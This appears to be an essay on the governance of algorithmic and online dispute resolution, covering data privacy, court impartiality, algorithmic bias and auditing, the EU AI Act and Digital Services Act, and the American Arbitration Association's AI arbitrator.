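
In 2017 Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh acknowledged the dangers of keeping so much data. Removing names may not make people anonymous, because someone can match the remaining details with other information. They cite Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who showed that knowing a few of a person's film ratings and their rough dates could be enough to find that person in Netflix's supposedly anonymous data. Tenants in deposit disputes would be even easier to identify, because a landlord who knew the address, the sum and the moving date would recognize them at once.

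The authors also worry about leaks, hacking and inaccurate records, and about institutions sharing or selling data that others then use to discriminate. They mention an online pharmacy that was fined for selling customers' data to marketing companies. In the deposit example, a company that screens tenants for landlords would find a list of people who dispute deductions useful. If tenants knew the list existed, some would give up their deposits rather than risk being on it. The records would then underrepresent the tenants with the most to fear, and the court might conclude that these tenants had few problems.

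Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh replied that the new online courts were already addressing these issues, though the issues would need continuing attention. They gave no details at that point. The risk also depends on what a court does with the records. It could compare groups of tenants using files without names and delete the files afterwards. The most ambitious uses in the proposal are also the most intrusive, because a court would need transcripts to review a mediator's conduct, and names and addresses to send refunds to people who never complained.

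### Can a court prevent disputes and still judge them?

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh leave this question open. In 2017 they called data-driven prevention "unchartered territory" for courts and asked for ethical and regulatory guidelines. They wanted courts to be transparent about it, which companies had not been. Transparency would help people see a conflict of interest but wouldn't remove it. The article ends by listing unresolved questions, including what neutrality means.

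SquareTrade, one of their own examples, shows the difficulty. *Digital Justice* explains that SquareTrade's software had to seem impartial between buyers and sellers, then presents the company's later move into insuring electronic devices as a shift from resolving problems to anticipating them. But an insurer has a financial interest in whether a claim succeeds, so a customer with a broken phone could hardly regard it as neutral.

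Colin Rule, who built eBay's system, argues for prevention in the American Arbitration Association's *Quantifying AI's Impact on Dispute Resolution*. He compares most dispute resolvers to an ambulance at the bottom of a cliff and says that a railing at the top would be much better. The same article describes software that helps lawyers estimate their exposure before a conflict escalates, and tools that flag risky clauses while a company is drafting a contract. The company might then treat its customers better, or write a contract that leaves them less to claim. In slides posted by Santa Clara University (2026), Rule also warned that "it's easy to build an online kangaroo court" and listed perverse incentives among the things to monitor.

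A court has no customers to please, but it could still compromise its impartiality. It would be doing ordinary judging if it ruled on the cleaning fee once and applied that ruling to the next tenant. But if it searched its records, picked out the rental company and demanded the company's books before anyone had asked for wider refunds, it would be deciding an accusation it had made itself. It could avoid this by reporting the pattern to a consumer agency, which could bring a case before a judge who had taken no part in the search.

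That wouldn't help if the complaint were about the court's own attempt to prevent disputes. If the court wrote a standard lease to reduce deposit disputes and a tenant later argued that the lease was unfair, the tenant would have good reason to want a judge from outside that court.

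## How courts, regulators and platforms should govern algorithms that resolve disputes

Software that settles disputes is harder for an outside judge to review than a lease that a court has written, because even the people who run the software may not know how it reaches its results. In 2017 Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh warned that such software may learn from skewed data, reflect its designers' biases, behave unpredictably and be opaque to the people it affects.

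Rabinovich-Einy's example of skewed data in *The Vanishing Third Party* (2025, in Hebrew) is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It draws on data such as where people live and their past encounters with the police. If officers patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily and stop Black people more readily, a Black defendant can have a longer record than a white defendant who behaved in the same way.

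The training data for civil disputes is also unrepresentative. Most settlements are confidential, so software is trained mainly on published decisions, which cover a small and unusual share of disputes. In New York, where most debtors who are sued lose by default, a program trained on debt judgments would predict that creditors nearly always win, even though courts seldom examined their claims.

Designers can introduce bias without being prejudiced. If a court trains its negotiation software to maximize settlements, the software may learn to suggest low offers to tenants who need a quick resolution, because those tenants accept them.

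Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh thought unpredictability was perhaps the most disturbing problem, particularly in systems that keep learning. A program that passes a test in January might treat people differently by June. A court that rents a language model faces much the same risk whenever the supplier replaces it with a new version.

Rabinovich-Einy distinguishes transparency, which is openness about how a system works and what information it uses, from explainability, which is giving the person affected an explanation. A court could publish its whole program and still be unable to tell a tenant why she lost. Rabinovich-Einy adds that errors made on a huge scale do the most harm to people such as immigrants and the poor, who have the least means to challenge them.

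### What they proposed in 2017

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh wrote that the effect of algorithms on justice would depend on whether people could rigorously monitor how the algorithms operate and what values guide their design. They also wanted affected groups to help design the procedures. Nonprofits representing people without lawyers had already begun to do so, and Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh thought such groups could influence which problems a system accepts, its wording and what it shows on the screen. They called for openness about dispute prevention, including publishing the rules for it.

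These recommendations are sensible, but they leave out details a court would need to apply them. A court that monitors its software will almost certainly find some gap between groups, and the authors do not say how large a gap should make it stop using the software. Nor do they say what happens when an affected group objects. Critics of New York's debt-collection plan got a reply but no power to change the plan. The authors also described bias and opacity in learning algorithms as far from resolved.

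### Would platforms copy an open court?

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh expected most disputes to stay outside the courts, no matter how good online courts became. By 2017, large platforms were already handling hundreds of millions of disputes a year, mostly with automated systems that outsiders couldn't inspect. They hoped courts would develop an open, public model of ODR that would also lead to fairer practices on private platforms, but they didn't explain how it would influence them.

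Competition from online tribunals could influence how platforms resolve disputes. Suppose a marketplace's software refuses a buyer a C$400 refund. If the buyer can take the seller to an online tribunal for a C$75 fee, the marketplace has some reason to decide as the tribunal would, because otherwise its sellers will keep having to defend claims there. This would be little help to a buyer who has lost C$40, and a company may be able to use its terms of service to send users to private arbitration instead.

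Platforms also have reasons not to follow. Detailed rules can help people who file false claims, and published outcomes might reveal that the software favors the large sellers who pay most of the fees. Customers seldom choose a marketplace for its dispute process, since most learn about it only when something goes wrong. So far, most of the influence has gone from platforms to courts, with the people who built eBay's system going on to sell software to courts.

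The European Union's experience is also discouraging. From 2016 to July 2025, it ran a public website where consumers could complain about online purchases and ask the trader to use an approved dispute resolution body. Traders could ignore these requests, and they agreed in only about 2% of complaints. The site only passed complaints along, so it was a much weaker model than an online court, but the low uptake suggests that companies won't join a public scheme just because it exists.

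Rabinovich-Einy's team seems to have similar doubts. On the project website, DRA Lab's *The Vanishing Third Party*, they warn that without a new theory, the motives of private platforms and the courts' desire to reduce their caseloads will shape automation. If that is right, courts will not necessarily set a good example, because a court with a long backlog may be as tempted as a company to prefer whatever closes cases quickly.

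### The rules that the project promised

The later work repeats the call for governance but does not yet set out the rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Dispute Resolution* (2021), Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh called the new kind of dispute resolution they expected as AI and online dispute resolution merged "AI-DR". At the time, AI was mostly used to predict outcomes. They argued that the new processes had to be fair, trustworthy and accountable as well as efficient, and that people had to see them that way. They did not specify which design choices would achieve this.

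In 2022 Rabinovich-Einy won a European Research Council grant for a project on DRA. According to the project's entry, *Intelligente Computer als Richter*, in the EU research database CORDIS, she set out to develop a normative framework for just DRA, a typology for designing just automated processes, model procedural rules for courts, and new methods of evaluation. She also planned to study real data from France, the Netherlands, the United States and Israel, run laboratory experiments and conduct interviews.

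As of November 2026, no title in DRA Lab's *Our Publications* list mentions a framework, a typology or model rules. The list omits *The Vanishing Third Party*, so one of these may have appeared elsewhere. But the University of Haifa doesn't mention model rules in its summaries of the lab's articles either. The team has published a study of online tribunals in Israel, the article that adds prevention to the stages of a dispute, and work on AI in international courts. A review of research on AI and legitimacy is forthcoming. Another paper is about how race, gender and priming affect language models' predictions of convictions, and could contribute to the promised evaluation methods.

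*The Vanishing Third Party* comes closest to a framework, but it is a guide for research and doesn't give courts criteria for rejecting software. Rabinovich-Einy sets out four principles: researchers should recognize that procedure affects outcomes, pay attention to the kind of dispute and the people in it, combine theory with evidence, and study participants' views alongside case records. She also wants them to examine access to justice, procedural justice and the link between procedure and results.

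She also says the research is difficult because private companies control much of the data, public bodies lack policies for collecting it, and researchers can rarely assign real cases to a human or a machine at random. Still, she thinks letting automation develop without a normative framework grounded in data would endanger equality, fairness and justice.

Taken together, the works from 2017 to 2025 ask for different things from courts, regulators and platforms:

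| | What the authors ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Monitor the software and the values behind it, involve affected groups, and publish the rules for prevention | How often to test, how large a gap to accept, and who can switch the software off |
| Regulators | Develop guidelines for prevention, and new safeguards to replace or supplement those designed for human third parties | Who enforces them, and with what penalties |
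| Platforms | Adopt fairer and more open practices, with courts as a model | Whether they must publish data, explain decisions or allow appeals |

Rabinovich-Einy and her co-authors seldom address regulators directly. Their 2017 call for guidelines concerned prevention by courts, and in 2025 Rabinovich-Einy called for new principles without saying who should write them.

### What European law requires

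The EU's AI Act now supplies some of the missing detail. It classifies AI as high-risk if a court is meant to use it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Similar uses in ADR are also high-risk, though the Act's preamble limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk. The preamble also states that the final decision must remain a human one.

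Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, document how the systems work and make it possible for people to oversee them. Public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Someone affected by a decision with legal consequences can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. These requirements are more specific than anything Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh proposed, though the Act doesn't specify when a difference between groups is too large.

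The duties for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published in July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as December 2, 2027. The delay covers the administration of justice, as the software company Secure Privacy notes in *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. In the meantime, European courts must still comply with data-protection law.

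The amendments may also make it easier to look for bias. To check whether software treats ethnic groups differently, an auditor needs data on people's ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for some processing of such data.

The Act will probably not cover some of the software that matters most in this field. A questionnaire that follows rules written by people is unlikely to meet the Act's definition of AI, though Sela objected that the layout of such a questionnaire can steer people. Informal use is another difficulty. Rabinovich-Einy mentions a judge who relied on ChatGPT in a decision, and Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite an American appeals judge who admitted using it to help decide a case. The Act's high-risk duties depend on a system's intended use, so they are harder to apply to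 a judge who privately consults a general chatbot than to a court that buys a program for drafting judgments.

Platforms have had to comply with a separate law, the Digital Services Act, since February 2024. A platform that removes someone's post or suspends an account for breaking its rules has to give reasons and allow the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. It can't rely on automation alone to decide the complaint. The user can also go to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but that body's decision does not bind the platform. Platforms must publish figures on these disputes and on the accuracy of their automated moderation. The smallest companies are exempt from most of these rules.

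Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh hoped platforms would accept duties like these by following the courts' example. But these duties apply to disputes between a platform and its users over content and accounts. A seller can rely on them if a marketplace takes down a listing as counterfeit, but a buyer who wants a refund for a broken lamp cannot. ODR developed around disputes like the buyer's, which this part of the law largely leaves to the platform.

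### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in documents, according to the law firm Dechert in *Could AI Decide Your Next Dispute*. At launch, both sides had to agree to use it. Li writes in *How AI has supercharged dispute resolution and arbitration* that generative AI makes it possible to resolve disputes without human experts presiding, but the association initially kept a human arbitrator to review the AI's draft award, change it if necessary and sign it.

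This is a fairly easy case by the standards of 2017. Construction companies often have lawyers and can choose a human arbitrator instead. The draft includes reasons that the losing side can challenge, although a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer. The association trained the system on past construction awards, which are relevant examples, but if earlier arbitrators were too hard on small subcontractors with poor paperwork, the AI may be too.

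Much depends on the human reviewer. Rabinovich-Einy cites research by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues on doctors who used AI to read medical images. The AI worked best in a department where doctors routinely questioned its results. An arbitrator with a polished draft and little time might not question it. The association could publish how often its arbitrators change the draft, but a low rate might mean either good drafts or careless review. It could find out which by planting errors in drafts for closed cases and counting how many the arbitrators catch.

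Dechert reports that the association plans to extend the AI arbitrator to other kinds of dispute. The association also announced a simulator for June 2026 that would use the same AI reasoning to produce practice decisions in commercial and construction cases. A researcher could test it for bias by submitting one case twice, changing only the name or size of the company, and checking whether the result changed. But the simulator could also give a new advantage to companies that arbitrate often, since they could try 50 versions of an argument and keep the one that wins. An opponent with a single dispute would be much less likely to do this. The association could reduce the imbalance by giving both sides in a live case the same number of free simulations.

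Consent would also mean less if the expansion reached consumers, who often accept arbitration in terms they haven't read. An AI arbitrator used in the EU would probably count as high-risk under EU law from December 2027, because its awards bind the parties. That law doesn't cover a dispute between two American builders, who depend mainly on the association's own rules and on American courts, which overturn awards only on narrow grounds.

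### Publishing the code and checking the results

Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh acknowledged in 2017, citing the law professor Anupam Chander, that requiring courts and companies to publish their code has limits. Code can treat everyone identically and still produce unequal results because the data reflect an unequal world. In a learning system, the published material may be billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Disclosure alone also doesn't correct a bias that someone finds.

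But people can check a system's results without understanding its code. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh expected dispute data to reveal biases in the algorithms, and the paired cases in the simulator would test for them directly. This is a good reply to the objection and probably the most useful part of their approach to governance. The auditor would still have to decide which results ought to be equal.

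Suppose a court's software flags tenants' claims that are likely to fail. Of 1,000 claims in English, 200 are bad, and of 1,000 translated claims, 400 are. In each group, the software catches three quarters of the bad claims, and three quarters of its flags are correct. By these measures it is equally accurate for both groups, but it wrongly flags 50 of the 800 good English claims, or about 6%, and 100 of the 600 good translated ones, or about 17%. A tenant with a good claim is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if her claim was translated.

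The dispute over COMPAS was similar. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. The company replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. When the underlying rates differ between groups, an imperfect program generally can't meet both standards, so a court has to choose. For a tenant with a good claim, the rate of wrongful flags seems to matter more. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh don't say which standard they would use.

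A tenant who loses also can't learn why from an audit of thousands of cases. She still needs reasons for the decision in her own case and a way to contest it.

### Should people still deal with a person?

Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy end their chapter with a moral question, which they don't answer, about losing all contact with a human third party. That question would still be open even if the audits found nothing wrong and software decided cases as well as people do.

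*The Vanishing Third Party* offers part of a case for keeping human third parties. Rabinovich-Einy points out that besides settling disputes, they develop rules and tell everyone else what is acceptable. She draws on Martin Shapiro, who argued that people in every society have taken their quarrels to a third person. Responsibility is another reason to keep humans involved. A judge who evicts a family has to answer for it, and the family can speak to someone who understands what it is to lose a home. If a program made the same decision, nobody would have had to face the family, even if its explanation were kinder.

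But human contact takes time and money, as British Columbia's tribunal has found. Some debtors in New York might also do better with a fair program that answered the same evening than with a judge they will never meet.

European law aims to keep a human responsible for the decision, which is slightly different from the human contact the chapter has in mind. A rule that a person must decide would not guarantee that contact, because an arbitrator can read the documents and sign an award without communicating with either side. Michigan's online traffic cases work in much the same way.

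A court could instead let people ask for a short conversation with a judge or mediator before it decides. Most parents in a custody dispute would probably ask for one, unlike most drivers with a speeding ticket. The danger is that courts would ration these conversations by the value of the claim. Colin Rule's forecast reserved face-to-face treatment for very complex or valuable cases, so a tenant fighting over a deposit would get a program even though two companies fighting over millions would get a judge. If human contact matters for the reasons Rabinovich-Einy suggests, the tenant deserves it at least as much as the companies do.
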